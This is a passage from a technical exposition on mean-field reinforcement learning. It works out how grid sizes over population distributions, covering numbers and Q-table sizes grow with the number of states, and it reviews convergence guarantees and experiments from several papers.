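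The dependence on |S| remains, because the shares of the population in the |S| states must add up to 1, which leaves a simplex with |S| − 1 dimensions. Letting N go to infinity also enlarges the set of possible distributions. Twenty agents in ten states can form about ten million histograms, while an infinite population can have any distribution in the simplex. Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2023), in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality*, acknowledge that the larger set is a drawback. They take the limit anyway because all agents can then follow the same randomised policy, whereas the best plan for a finite group may require identical agents to act differently.

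A computer usually has to divide a continuous space of dimension d into cells, and each cell becomes an individual state. Ten cells along each axis make 10ᵈ states, so |S| is already exponential in d before anyone builds a grid over distributions.

### Counting the grid points

The simplest grid allows only shares that are multiples of 1/m. Imagine dividing the population into m equal blocks and placing each block in a state. The number of grid points is then the same as the number of histograms of m agents, which dots and dividers gave earlier:

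C(m + |S| − 1, |S| − 1).

As Carmona and Laurière note, the histograms of a finite population can therefore serve as the grid. Here m plays the role that N played in the finite game, except that the programmer can choose m.

(Bayraktar and colleagues print a similar formula, (M + N − 1)!/((N − 1)! M!) for N agents and M cells, which seems to have the two letters interchanged. Three agents can divide between two cells in four ways: 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3. The printed formula gives six, and swapping the letters gives four.)

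The numbers below are for shares in steps of 5% (m = 20). The last column is the largest possible rounding error, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the true and rounded shares.

| States \|S\| | Grid points at m = 20 | Largest total error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 231 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 10,626 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10,015,005 | 0.25 |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10²² | 1.6 |

The requirement that shares add up to 1 greatly reduces the number of grid points. If the nine free shares in the ten-state case could each take any of the 21 values independently, there would be 21⁹ combinations, about 80,000 times as many.

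The second column grows quickly, but not exponentially. For fixed m and large |S|, the count is close to |S|ᵐ/m!, a polynomial in |S|. But the last column shows that the approximation gets worse as |S| grows if the step size stays the same. Suppose the population is spread evenly over 100 states, with 1% in each. The best approximation on a grid with 5% steps puts 5% in each of 20 states and nothing in the other 80. Each share is off by at most four percentage points, but the errors add up to 1.6, out of a maximum of 2 for any two distributions.

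*Quantization of Discrete Probability Distributions* (Reznik, 2010) works out the errors for grids of this kind. To find the nearest grid point, you multiply each share by m and round to a whole number. If the results don't add up to m, you adjust the entries with the largest rounding errors. For an equal split among three states with m = 10, each entry is 3.33 and rounds to 3. The remaining block can go to any state, giving 40%, 30% and 30%. The total error is 0.133, the largest possible for this grid. For an even number of states, the largest total error is |S|/(2m), provided that m is at least |S|/2.

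Reznik was interested in compressing distributions, and a huge grid is no obstacle to that. Rounding a distribution to the grid takes time proportional to |S|, and a label for one of the ten million points in the ten-state grid fits in 24 bits. The grid's size becomes a problem in reinforcement learning because the learner has to find and store a value for every point.

### Holding the error fixed

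A fair comparison between different numbers of states keeps the accuracy the same. The mesh size ε is the largest distance from any distribution to the nearest grid point. If ε is 0.1 in total absolute difference, at most 5% of the population has to change state to turn a distribution into its rounded version. (Each agent in the wrong state counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.)

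By Reznik's formula, a mesh size of ε requires m to be about |S|/(2ε), which is 5|S| at ε = 0.1. Each added state therefore raises m by five and, for large |S|, multiplies the number of grid points by about 15, so the grid now grows exponentially with |S|.

A better arrangement than a grid might need fewer points. The covering number is the smallest number of points such that every distribution is within ε of at least one of them. Comparing volumes gives a lower bound on this number.

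With three states, the first two shares x and y determine the third. The possible pairs (x, y) form a right triangle with two sides of length 1. If a distribution is within ε of a grid point, the differences in x and y add up to at most ε, so the pair lies in a diamond around the grid point. The diamond consists of four copies of the triangle, each scaled by a factor of ε, so its area is 4ε² times the triangle's. At ε = 0.1 that is 4%, so covering the triangle takes at least 25 diamonds.

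The same argument works for any number of states. Each additional state adds a dimension, which doubles the number of pieces in the diamond and multiplies the relative volume of each piece by ε. One grid point therefore covers at most a fraction (2ε)^(|S|−1) of the simplex, and the covering number is at least

(1/(2ε))^(|S|−1).

| States \|S\| | m needed for ε = 0.1 | Points in the regular grid | Fewest points in any grid |
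|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 | at least 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 120 | at least 25 |
| 5 | 24 | 20,475 | at least 625 |
| 10 | 50 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | at least 2 × 10⁶ |
| 100 | 500 | about 2 × 10¹¹⁵ | at least 10⁶⁹ |

For large |S|, the two counts are far apart, so a better grid might need far fewer points. But the number of points in any grid must still grow by a factor of at least 5, on average, for each added state. Reznik also found that a fine regular grid is fairly efficient in another respect, since rearranging the same number of points can at most roughly halve the largest error in any single share.

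Carmona and Laurière state that, for a fixed number of states, the covering number is of order ε^−(|S|−1) as ε shrinks. With ten states, halving the mesh size therefore takes about 2⁹ = 512 times as many points. They caution that the constant in front may depend on the dimension, so this rate alone doesn't determine how the covering number changes as |S| grows with ε fixed. That change depends on how one measures distance.

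### How the choice of distance changes the count

Carmona and Laurière use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in shares. For a fixed number of states, replacing it with the total absolute difference changes only constants. But at a fixed Euclidean error, the covering number grows only polynomially in |S|.

A short argument with random samples proves this. Draw k agents independently from a population with distribution μ and compute their histogram. The share in state s has variance μ(s)(1 − μ(s))/k, and adding this up over all states gives less than 1/k. The average squared Euclidean distance between the histogram and μ is therefore below 1/k, so at least one possible histogram must lie within 1/√k of μ. This is true for every μ. The grid of all histograms of k agents therefore has a Euclidean mesh size of at most 1/√k, however many states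 there are. (Nobody has to draw the samples, because the argument only shows that a nearby grid point exists.)

For an error of 0.1, k = 100 is enough, and the grid has C(100 + |S| − 1, 100) points, which is a polynomial of degree 100 in |S|. With 1,000 states, the grid has about 10¹⁴⁴ points, compared with at least 10⁶⁹⁸ for an error of 0.1 in total absolute difference. Both grids are too large to use in practice, but the first grows far more slowly as states are added.

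A grid based on Euclidean distance needs fewer points because Euclidean distance is a weaker measure of closeness. Suppose one population is spread evenly over the first 500 of 1,000 states and another over the remaining 500. They have no state in common, so their total absolute difference is 2, the maximum. But the share in each state differs by only 0.002, so the Euclidean distance is about 0.063. A grid with a Euclidean mesh size of 0.1 can round both populations to the same point.

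Whether this matters depends on the rewards. If agents pay a crowding penalty equal to the share of the population in their own state, a small Euclidean error changes the reward only slightly. If the reward is instead the share of the population in the first 500 states, it falls from 1 to 0 between the two populations. Its Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is then about 16, and in general it is √|S|/2. Keeping the error in this reward fixed requires a Euclidean mesh size proportional to 1/√|S|, so the grid again grows exponentially. A bound stated for Euclidean distance can therefore seem to depend only mildly on |S| because its Lipschitz constant also grows with |S|.

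### Continuous states

If the individual state is a point in d-dimensional space and each axis has ten cells, there are 10ᵈ states. The volume bound at ε = 0.1 then gives at least 5^(10ᵈ − 1) grid points. This is doubly exponential in d, because d appears in the exponent of an exponent. The bound is about two million in one dimension, 10⁶⁹ in two, and 10⁶⁹⁸ in three.

Bayraktar and colleagues analyse this kind of double discretisation, in which the modeller first cuts the space into cells and then puts a grid on the distributions over cells. Their bound on the resulting loss is proportional to the width of the cells plus the mesh size of the grid. Narrower cells reduce the first term but create more states, so the grid needs more points to keep the same mesh size. In the plane, halving the width of the cells turns 100 states into 400. At ε = 0.1, this raises the minimum number of grid points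 from 10⁶⁹ to about 10²⁷⁹.

The total absolute difference is arguably too strict for a continuous space, though. If everybody moves one cell to the right, the population has hardly changed, but the difference can be as large as if everybody had moved across the map. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance people must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it stays small when everybody moves only one cell.

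Even so, the growth remains doubly exponential. *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff* (2024) includes a short proof that at most exp((5/ε)ᵈ) points are enough to cover all distributions on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, to within a Wasserstein distance of ε. It works by building the grid:

1. Place n evenly spaced points along each axis, nᵈ in total, and move every agent to a nearby point. Nobody has to move more than 1/n along any axis.
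2. Round the share at each point to a multiple of 1/nᵈ. To do this cheaply, follow a path that visits all the points in steps of length 1/n. At each point, leave as many whole blocks of size 1/nᵈ as possible and carry the remainder to the next point.

The remainder is smaller than one block, and the path has length at most nᵈ⁻¹, so the second step moves the population by at most 1/n on average. The total error is at most 2/n. The number of grid points is the number of ways to place nᵈ blocks on nᵈ points, which is less than 4 to the power nᵈ.

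| Dimension d | Cells or points, 10ᵈ | Fewest grid points for a total difference of 0.1 | Grid points that suffice for a Wasserstein error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 2 × 10⁶ | 92,378 |
| 2 | 100 | about 10⁶⁹ | about 5 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 10⁶⁹⁸ | about 10⁶⁰⁰ |

The last column gives only an upper bound, but a much smaller grid is impossible for small errors. *On Emergence and Complexity of Ergodic Decompositions* (Berger and Bochi, 2019) proves that the logarithm of the covering number grows like ε⁻ᵈ, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of 1/ε. The upper bound in this result comes from *Quantitative concentration inequalities for empirical measures on non-compact spaces* (Bolley, Guillin and Villani), which shows that the covering number for distributions is at most about (1/ε)ᴺ, where N is the number of balls needed to cover the underlying space.

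To prove the lower bound, Berger and Bochi construct a large family of distributions that are all far apart. They take M points in the space, each at least δ from the others, choose half of them, and spread the population evenly over the chosen half. If two such choices differ enough, at least a quarter of the population has to move a distance of at least δ to get from one distribution to the other. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is then at least δ/4, so no grid point can be less than δ/8 from both. Berger and Bochi show that one can find at least e^(πM/64)/√(2M) choices that all differ this much from one another, which is exponential in M. In d dimensions, M is of order δ⁻ᵈ.

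The constants in this bound are weak. For M = 1,000 points spaced 0.1 apart in three dimensions, the bound implies only that a grid covering all distributions to within 0.012 needs at least 5 × 10¹⁹ points. In four dimensions, with M = 10,000, it gives 10²¹¹.

### Is the grid to blame?

These counts apply to methods that store a separate value near every distribution. Another method might store the Q-function more compactly or cover only the distributions that matter, but in the worst case neither removes the exponential growth.

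Suppose first that we want to store a function on the simplex and know only that it is Lipschitz with constant 1, so its value changes by no more than the distance between two distributions. We can pick M distributions that are all at least 2h apart and give the function either a bump or a dent of height h at each one, sloping back to zero at a distance of h. The bumps and dents don't overlap, so each can be chosen independently, which gives 2ᴹ different functions. Any two of them differ by 2h somewhere. If h is slightly more than ε, no single stored function can approximate both to within ε, so a format that can handle all of them needs at least M bits.

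By the volume bound, M can be at least (1/(4h))^(|S|−1). For an accuracy of 0.05, this is about two million bits for ten states and 10⁶⁹ bits for a hundred. The argument applies to any format, including the weights of a neural network. *Hierarchical Integral Probability Metrics* (2024) uses the same connection to get an upper bound on the number of meaningfully different Lipschitz functions of a distribution, by combining the covering number of the distributions with a bound that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov published in 1961.

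A planner doesn't necessarily need the whole function, however, and may care only about the best decision from today's distribution. Finding it can still take exponentially many evaluations. Suppose agents can move to any state in one step, so that the planner can produce any distribution it likes. Every agent gets the same reward, which depends only on μ:

r(μ) = max(0, h − ‖μ − μ*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the total absolute difference. The reward is zero except near one distribution μ*, where it rises to h. The algorithm knows everything except μ*, and it can ask for the reward at any distribution it chooses.

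Suppose every query so far has returned zero. If the queried distributions don't cover the simplex to within h, an undiscovered μ* could lie more than h away from all of them, but the reward could also be zero everywhere. With h = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the planner's best discounted total is 0.9 in the first case (moving to μ* in one step and staying there) and 0 in the second, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.45 in one of them. To guarantee a smaller error, the algorithm has to query at least 5^(|S|−1) distributions, by the volume bound above.

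Random guessing doesn't help much. If μ* is equally likely to be any of M distributions spaced at least 2h apart, each question can rule out only one of them, so finding it with 50% probability takes about M/2 questions. For 100 states and h = 0.1, M is at least 2.5⁹⁹, or about 10³⁹.

Proofs of this kind are called adversary arguments because they imagine an opponent who fixes the problem only after seeing the questions. Chow and Tsitsiklis used one in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (1988) to find lower bounds for discounted decision problems with continuous states, then proved tight lower bounds in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (1989). Under their smoothness conditions, a problem with n state dimensions and m action dimensions requires at least on the order of 1/ε^(2n+m) questions. The state dimension counts twice because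 the transition probabilities depend on both the current state and the next one.

Their 1988 algorithm is a grid method, which solves the problem on a coarse grid first and then refines the answer. So in the worst case, grids are close to the best any method can do. The exact exponent doesn't carry over to every mean-field problem. Without common noise, the lifted process moves to a single known distribution instead of spreading its probability smoothly over many. The example with μ* shows that exponential growth still occurs without common noise.

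Chow and Tsitsiklis's bounds apply to finding the optimal value to within ε. In their 1989 paper, they remarked that similar bounds would readily follow for finding a nearly optimal policy. In a 2007 erratum, they wrote that this is most likely true but that their short argument didn't establish it. In the example with μ*, the extension to policies is straightforward. Whatever policy the algorithm returns, an opponent can place μ* away from the first 45 distributions that the policy would produce and from those the algorithm queried. Discounting then limits the policy's total reward to less than 1% of the best possible.

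All of these lower bounds allow any Lipschitz reward, including rewards that nobody would use to model a real population. They also assume that the algorithm can only evaluate the reward at individual points. An algorithm given the formula for r(μ) above would find μ* immediately.

Assuming a smoother reward reduces the number of questions, but |S| stays in the exponent. If the reward's slope has to change gradually, as well as its value, a bump of height h has to be about √h wide instead of h, so the count falls to roughly its square root. For 100 states, that would still be more than 10³⁰.

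More specific structure can remove the exponential growth. The ordinary Q-table is enough if the population affects neither rewards nor transitions. Suppose instead that rewards and transitions depend on the population only through the share of agents who are infected, and that this share and the planner's action determine the next share. Then a grid over the infected share is enough, and with steps of 1% it has 101 points regardless of the number of states.

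## What does the grid cost a learning algorithm?

A planner's Q-function takes two inputs: the population distribution and the joint rule h, which gives the probability of every action in every individual state. A table has to divide both into steps. With ten states and three actions, steps of 5% give about ten million distributions and about 4 × 10²³ rules, so the rules account for most of the table's size.

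### Filling in the table

Carmona and Laurière set out the basic method, tabular mean-field Q-learning, for a planner who sees the distribution but doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities. (They minimise costs. The version here maximises rewards, which only reverses the signs.)

1. Choose a finite grid of population distributions and a finite grid of action mixes. A joint rule assigns one of these mixes to each individual state.
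2. Make a table with one entry for each pair of a grid distribution μ and a rule h, and set all entries to zero.
3. Pick a pair, let the whole population follow h from μ, and observe the average reward r and the next distribution.
4. Replace the next distribution with the nearest grid point, μ′. This is called projection.
5. Update the entry for the pair, then go back to step 3:

Q(μ, h) ← (1 − η) Q(μ, h) + η [ r + γ max over h′ of Q(μ′, h′) ].

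The learning rate η is 1/(1 + n)^κ, where n is the number of visits to the pair so far and κ is a constant between 1/2 and 1. This is ordinary Q-learning except for the projection, which is needed because the next distribution would usually have no row in the table without it.

The projection also changes the problem slightly. In the earlier example with two districts and γ = 0.9, the best plan when district A has 90% of the population moves 4/9 of A's residents and is worth −0.8. On a grid with steps of 10%, the closest rule moves 40% of them. The planner loses 0.4 for the uneven split and 0.36 for the moves, and A is left with 54% of the population, which the projection rounds to 50%. The entry settles at −0.76, which is better than any real plan can achieve, because the rounding removes A's remaining excess of four percentage points at no loss to the planner. In reality the planner has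 to move those people at the next step, so the rule is worth only about −0.83.

### Why actions multiply the cost

A mix of |A| actions has |A| − 1 free numbers, and the planner picks a separate mix for each of the |S| states. Let ε_S be the mesh size of the grid of distributions and ε_A that of the grid of mixes. For a given number of states and actions, an efficient table has on the order of

ε_S^−(|S|−1) · ε_A^−(|S|(|A|−1))

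entries. The two exponents add up to |S||A| − 1 in size. For ten states and three actions that is 9 + 20 = 29, so halving both mesh sizes multiplies the table by 2²⁹, or more than 500 million.

The table below counts the entries when all shares and probabilities are multiples of 5%. In the last column, everyone in the same individual state must take the same action, so there are only |A| to the power |S| rules.

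| States | Actions | Grid distributions | Entries with mixed rules | Entries with pure rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 21 | 9,261 | 84 |
| 3 | 2 | 231 | about 2.1 million | 1,848 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,771 | about 340 million | 28,336 |
| 3 | 3 | 231 | about 2.8 billion | 6,237 |
| 10 | 3 | about 10 million | about 4 × 10³⁰ | about 6 × 10¹¹ |

In their 2021 paper on dynamic programming, Gu and colleagues give a figure of 8,000 for two states and two actions at a precision of 0.05. They count 20 values for each of the three free numbers, whereas the 9,261 above comes from counting 21, including both 0 and 1.

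In their own experiment on this small problem, the table converged after only about 15 sweeps, where a sweep updates every entry once. But the grid made the best rule indistinguishable from its neighbours. The average reward in this problem depends only on the current distribution, so any two rules whose resulting distributions round to the same grid point have exactly the same value in the table.

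Their second example is a market with 20 possible prices and five supply levels, again in steps of 5%. As printed, the algorithm loops over every distribution and every rule, which would mean about 2 × 10⁹¹ entries, so the reported run must have used a shortcut that the description omits.

Pure rules make the table much smaller, and Carmona and Laurière analyse them separately. But their guarantee for pure rules is only relative to the best pure policy, which can be much worse than the best mixed one. In the two districts, pure rules can't produce an even split, so the planner's best option is to leave everyone in place and lose 0.4 at every step, for a total of −4 instead of −0.8.

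### What the theorem guarantees

For mixed rules, Carmona and Laurière prove that after enough updates the whole table is accurate. To look up a pair that isn't on the grid, the planner rounds both the distribution and the rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting value is within

ε + [ γL_V/(1 − γ) + L_r + γL_V L_Φ ] ε_S + [ (L_r + γL_V L_Φ)/(1 − γ) ] ε_A

of the true one, for every distribution and rule at once. The first term, ε, is the learning error, and the planner can make it as small as it likes by running more updates. The other two terms are the grid error. Extra updates don't reduce them at all, because the algorithm converges to the solution of the rounded problem.

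The three L's are Lipschitz constants. L_r bounds how fast the average reward changes with the distribution and the rule, L_Φ does the same for the next distribution, and L_V bounds how fast the optimal value changes with the distribution. The theorem assumes that all three are finite, that rewards are bounded, and that the algorithm keeps returning to every pair in the table.

If γL_Φ is below 1, the assumption about L_V follows from the others, with L_V = L_r/(1 − γL_Φ). This condition is quite restrictive. In the taxi fleet, suppose the planner sends every city taxi to the airport and every airport taxi to the city. If the airport's share of taxis is x, its next share is (1 − x)², which changes twice as fast as x near x = 0. So L_Φ is 2, and the condition holds only for γ below 1/2.

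When the condition fails, the optimal value may change much more abruptly. Carmona and Laurière extend the theorem to values that are only Hölder continuous, meaning that they change by at most a constant times the p-th power of the change in μ, for some p below 1. If p = 1/2, halving the grid error requires dividing the mesh size by four. For three states and two actions, this makes the table about 1,000 times larger instead of 32 times.

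The proof has three steps. To make the constants easier to follow, let γ = 0.9 and L_r = L_Φ = 1, which gives L_V = 10.

1. **Learning the rounded problem.** With projection, the planner faces an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions. A standard theorem on Q-learning says that the table gets within ε of this problem's exact solution.
2. **Comparing the rounded problem with the real one.** Each projection moves the population by up to ε_S, which changes its value by up to 10ε_S. Restricting the planner to rules on the grid costs up to another 10ε_A. Both errors recur at every later step, and the discounted weights 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 9, for a total of 90ε_S + 90ε_A.
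3. **Reading values between grid points.** Rounding the distribution and the rule once, to find the right entry, adds up to 10ε_S + 10ε_A.

The grid error is therefore at most 100ε_S + 100ε_A, and nine tenths of it comes from repeated rounding.

### Working out the size

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10 at γ = 0.9. To guarantee a grid error of at most 1, both mesh sizes have to be about 0.005. For three states and two actions, the table then has on the order of 200⁵, or about 3 × 10¹¹, entries. (This takes the constant in front as 1. The most efficient arrangement of grid points would bring it down to about 0.1.)

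At eight bytes per entry, 3 × 10¹¹ entries take up about 2.6 terabytes. The twenty-storey evacuation needed only 0.21 terabytes, because its policy didn't take the distribution as an input. For ten states and three actions, the same mesh sizes give about 5 × 10⁶⁶ entries.

The discount factor has a large effect. When L_r and L_Φ are both 1, the two multipliers in the theorem simplify to 1/(1 − γ)². The next table shows, for three states and two actions, what it takes to keep the grid error below a tenth of the range of possible values.

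| γ | Multiplier on each mesh size | Range of values | Mesh size needed | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 0 to 1.3 | 0.0375 | about 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 to 2 | 0.025 | about 10⁸ |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 to 10 | 0.005 | about 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0 to 100 | 0.0005 | about 3 × 10¹⁶ |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the real error may be much smaller. In the two-district example, a grid with steps of 10% gives a value for the best plan that is off by only 0.04. But a planner that doesn't know the true values can't tell whether its error is that small.

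### From values to decisions

Small errors in the table can lead to larger losses in the policy. If every value is within ε′ of the truth, the planner may choose a rule that is up to 2ε′ worse than the best one, because the table can overestimate the chosen rule by ε′ and underestimate the best one by ε′. If this happens at every step, the total loss can reach 2ε′/(1 − γ), which is 20ε′ at γ = 0.9. A table error of 1 therefore gives a bound of 20, which guarantees nothing about the policy because the most a planner can lose is 10. To guarantee a policy within 1 of the best, the meshes must be 20 times finer, and the table for three states and two actions grows to about 10¹⁸ entries.

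For pure rules, Carmona and Laurière instead assume a minimum gap, at each grid distribution, between the best rule and any rule not tied with it. If the table's error is small compared with this gap, the planner picks the right rules. But a finer grid includes distributions closer to the point where two rules are equally good, which can shrink the gap. Their convergence result therefore requires the error to shrink faster than the gap.

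### Covering time

Besides storing the table, the algorithm has to fill it, and each update changes only one entry. Carmona and Laurière define the covering time as a number of updates, T, such that any T updates in a row include every pair at least once. T can't be smaller than the number of entries in the table. If the planner has a simulator that accepts any pair, it can cycle through the pairs in a fixed order, and T then equals that minimum.

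At a million updates per second, one sweep through 3 × 10¹¹ entries takes almost four days. A sweep through the 4 × 10³⁰ entries for ten states and three actions would take about ten million times the age of the universe. Each update also needs the largest value in the row for the next distribution. In the first example, a row contains about eight million rules, so the program should keep track of the best one rather than search for it each time.

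Visiting pairs at random takes longer, because updates rarely pick the last few unvisited ones. If every update picked a pair uniformly at random, covering all 9,261 entries would take about 90,000 updates on average, the equivalent of nearly ten sweeps. For 3 × 10¹¹ entries, it would take the equivalent of about 27 sweeps.

Without a simulator of this kind, the planner has to learn from the distributions the population passes through. It usually does this with ε-greedy exploration, choosing the rule that currently looks best most of the time and a random rule otherwise. Most updates then go to promising rules, which is often sensible, but some distributions may come up very rarely or never. Carmona and Laurière point out that ε-greedy exploration alone doesn't satisfy their covering assumption. If random rules can eventually take the population from any grid point to any other, and the planner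 keeps exploring, a finite run is likely, but not certain, to cover the whole grid.

The theorem also requires far more than one sweep. Its bound on the number of updates grows at least as fast as T to the power 4.3, even with the best choice of κ (about 0.77). For the table with 9,261 entries, that is about 10¹⁷ updates before counting the other factors. The experiment by Gu and colleagues on a problem of this size took fewer than 140,000. Their population moved deterministically, so they had no noise to average out, and γ was only 0.5, but the bound is still clearly very loose. The size of the table is a more realistic guide to the minimum number of updates.

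### A table small enough to fill

The largest table in Carmona and Laurière's experiments is for a model of cybersecurity. Each computer is defended or undefended, and infected or susceptible, which gives four individual states. Infected computers spread the infection whether or not they are defended, and hackers also attack directly. At each step, the planner incurs a penalty of 0.3 for every defended computer and 0.5 for every infected one. It decides, for each of the four states, whether computers should keep their current level of protection or switch.

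With shares in steps of 1/30, the grid has 5,456 distributions. There are 16 pure rules, so the table has 87,296 entries. Mixed rules with the same steps would have required about five billion. Using only pure rules limits the planner less here than in the two districts, because an order to switch takes effect at a random time. Only about 15% of the computers that receive the order switch in a single step, so the planner can still split a group.

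Carmona and Laurière trained the table in three ways:

- updating all the entries in every sweep, with exact averages over the noise
- updating one ε-greedy rule per distribution in every sweep
- updating only the pairs that came up along simulated runs.

All three learned to steer the population to the same steady state from four different starting distributions. They also handled common noise, here an attack intensity that varied over time. But the paths differed slightly from a reference solution, and Carmona and Laurière attribute the difference to the grid.

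Small time steps make this problem worse. If 10% of the computers are undefended and the planner orders them all to switch, about 1.5% of the population switches in one step, which is less than half the grid spacing of 3.3%. If we ignore infections and recoveries, the projection puts the population back where it started, so the order has no effect in the table.

The experiment was also a favourable case for a grid. The discount factor was 0.25 per step, so a reward five steps ahead counted for only 0.1% of its value, and rounding errors had little time to build up. In Carmona and Laurière's other example, agents on a line of 11 positions move left, move right or stay in order to match a target distribution. They used only neural networks for this example, which generally requires mixed rules. A table with steps of 5% would have about 3 × 10³³ entries.

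### Using the histograms of a real population

If the population is small, a planner may not need to approximate the distribution. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that, for a finite team in which every agent knows the states and actions of all the others, a planner who sees only the histogram of states can do just as well. The planner's action is a count of how many agents in each state take each action. A table can have a row for every possible histogram, so no histogram has to be rounded.

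There are about 3 × 10¹³ ways to divide 20 agents among the 30 pairs formed by ten states and three actions. That is too many for most purposes, but the mean-field table with steps of 5% is far larger, with about 4 × 10³⁰ entries, because it distinguishes 231 action mixes in every state, even in a state that contains one agent or none.

The exact approach has two disadvantages. The next histogram is random, so a learner needs many visits to each entry. The agents also have to coordinate. If nine of ten people live in district A, exactly four of the nine should move, and someone has to decide which four. If each of the nine instead moves with probability 4/9, the number who move is typically off by one or two.

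For large populations, Bayraktar and colleagues let the number of agents, N, go to infinity, which removes the coordination problem. They then reintroduce a finite grid, consisting of the histograms of n imaginary agents, where n is small enough to be manageable and doesn't depend on N. They bound the loss relative to the original team with full information, so the programmer can choose n by weighing accuracy against computing time.

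### Averaging over nearby entries

Rounding to the nearest grid point is crude because it ignores every other point nearby. In their 2020 paper on cooperative learning, Gu and colleagues use kernel regression instead. Their grid is an ε-net of pairs (μ, h) with mesh size ε. To estimate the value of a pair that isn't in the net, the algorithm averages the values of the net points within ε of it, usually giving closer points more weight.

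In the two districts, the rule that moves 40% of A's residents leaves A with 54%. Projection treats this as 50%. A triangular kernel, whose weights fall linearly to zero at a distance of 0.1, gives a weight of 60% to the grid point at 50% and 40% to the one at 60%. The true values at these points are 0 and −0.2, so the weighted average is −0.08. This equals the true value at 54% because the value function is linear in this range. For a curved function, averaging would still leave some error.

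The algorithm first explores. For every net point, it records the average reward and next distribution from visits within ε of that point, and it stops exploring once each point has at least one such visit. It then applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to the recorded data until the values converge.

One visit is enough because Gu and colleagues assume no common noise, which makes the lifted process deterministic. For the same reason, the second phase doesn't need a small learning rate. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.5, fifteen sweeps shrink it by a factor of about 33,000.

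The final error has two main sources. Having only a finite net of distributions and rules adds at most

2L_r ε / ((1 − γL_Φ)(1 − γ)),

which is 200ε at γ = 0.9 with both constants equal to 1. This is about as large as the grid error in Carmona and Laurière's theorem, so the kernel brings no improvement in the worst case. The second source is that a visit may be up to ε away from the net point whose record it updates. Gu and colleagues' bound on this part is proportional to ε times the steepness of the kernel. But the weights have to fall to zero within a distance of about ε, so a finer net needs a steeper kernel, and this part of the bound doesn't shrink. It disappears if a simulator can start exactly at the net points, as it did in their experiments.

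The theorem also requires γ(2L_P + 1) to be below 1, where L_P measures how strongly the population affects the transition probabilities. If the population affects only rewards, L_P is zero and the condition always holds. At γ = 0.9, L_P must be below 1/18. In the taxi fleet, L_P is 1, so γ must be below 1/3.

### A cost that doesn't depend on N

The net has on the order of (1/ε)^(|S||A|−1) points, regardless of the number of agents. A table for N separate agents has (|S||A|)ᴺ entries. With two states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the net has about 1,000 points, and the table is larger once there are five agents. With ten states and three actions at the same ε, the net has about 10²⁹ points, and the table is larger only once there are 20 agents.

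Gu and colleagues also bound the time needed to explore the net. They assume that a sequence of at most M rules can bring the population close to any distribution from any other. This rules out, for example, a disease that leaves people immune for life, because the share who have never been infected can only fall. Let K be the number of rules in the net, which is of order (1/ε)^(|S|(|A|−1)), and let q be the probability of exploring at each step. The expected covering time is then at most

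(M + 1) · (K/q)^(M+1) · log(number of net points).

The planner has to hit on the right M rules to bring the population to a particular net point, and then the right rule once it arrives. Random exploration does this with probability at least (q/K)^(M+1), so the expected wait is at most roughly the inverse. With two states, two actions, ε = 0.1, M = 1 and constant exploration, the bound is about 140,000 steps for a net of 1,000 points. With ten states and three actions, K is about 10²⁰, and the bound grows as K² when M = 1.

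Gu and colleagues describe this covering time as polynomial in 1/ε, which is correct for a fixed model. But the exponent grows with |S||A|, so the covering time is exponential in the size of the model. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the number of samples as order log(1/ε), which can't be right in general, since the samples must include a visit near every point in the net.

### The traffic experiment

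Gu and colleagues tested the kernel method on a network in which many senders share a link of unknown capacity. A sender's individual state is its number of unsent packets, and its action is how many to send. If the average sending rate exceeds 0.4 per sender, the link drops some of the packets. The reward rises with the amount sent and falls with delays and losses. Gu and colleagues trained the planner on the infinite population, with a net spacing of 0.1 and γ = 0.5, and then applied its policy to groups of 5 to 100 senders.

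With up to ten senders, averaging made little difference. In a group of ten, every share is a multiple of 0.1, so the histogram always falls on the grid. Averaging helped considerably in larger groups. With 65 or more senders, the average total reward was 1.4 for the triangular kernel, 1.2 for an average over the three nearest points, and 1.07 for the nearest point alone. A kernel that gave equal weight to all points within ε did worse than the triangular one.

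They also compared the method with two algorithms that don't use a mean field. Deep PPQ, a multi-agent method based on neural networks, performed best with fewer than 35 senders but got steadily worse as the group grew. PCC-Vivace, in which each sender adjusts its own rate, did worst. The kernel method outperformed both in large groups, which means more than 50 senders according to the abstract and more than 40 according to the experiments section. These results support the claim that a mean-field learner performs better with many agents, but they come from a single problem with a coarse net and a short effective horizon, where a table is most practical.

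## Can neural networks replace the grid?

A neural network can take the population distribution as a list of |S| shares, so it doesn't need a grid. With 100 individual states the list has 100 entries, while any grid with a total rounding error of at most 0.1 needs at least 10⁶⁹ points.

A network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the error at sampled distributions, and the trained network also gives an output for every other distribution. If nearby distributions require similar decisions, a modest sample may be enough.

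Replacing the grid with a neural network means losing guarantees. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning relies on each update changing only one table entry. Changing a network weight affects the output everywhere, so an update that improves the output at one distribution can worsen it at another. The worst-case lower bounds on storage also apply to weights, so a network can succeed only if the function it has to represent is much simpler than an arbitrary Lipschitz function.

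### Rival coalitions on a grid

Shao, Shen and Laurière (2025) tried both a grid and neural networks in *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*. In these games, a few planners each direct a large coalition and compete with one another, like the two taxi companies described earlier.

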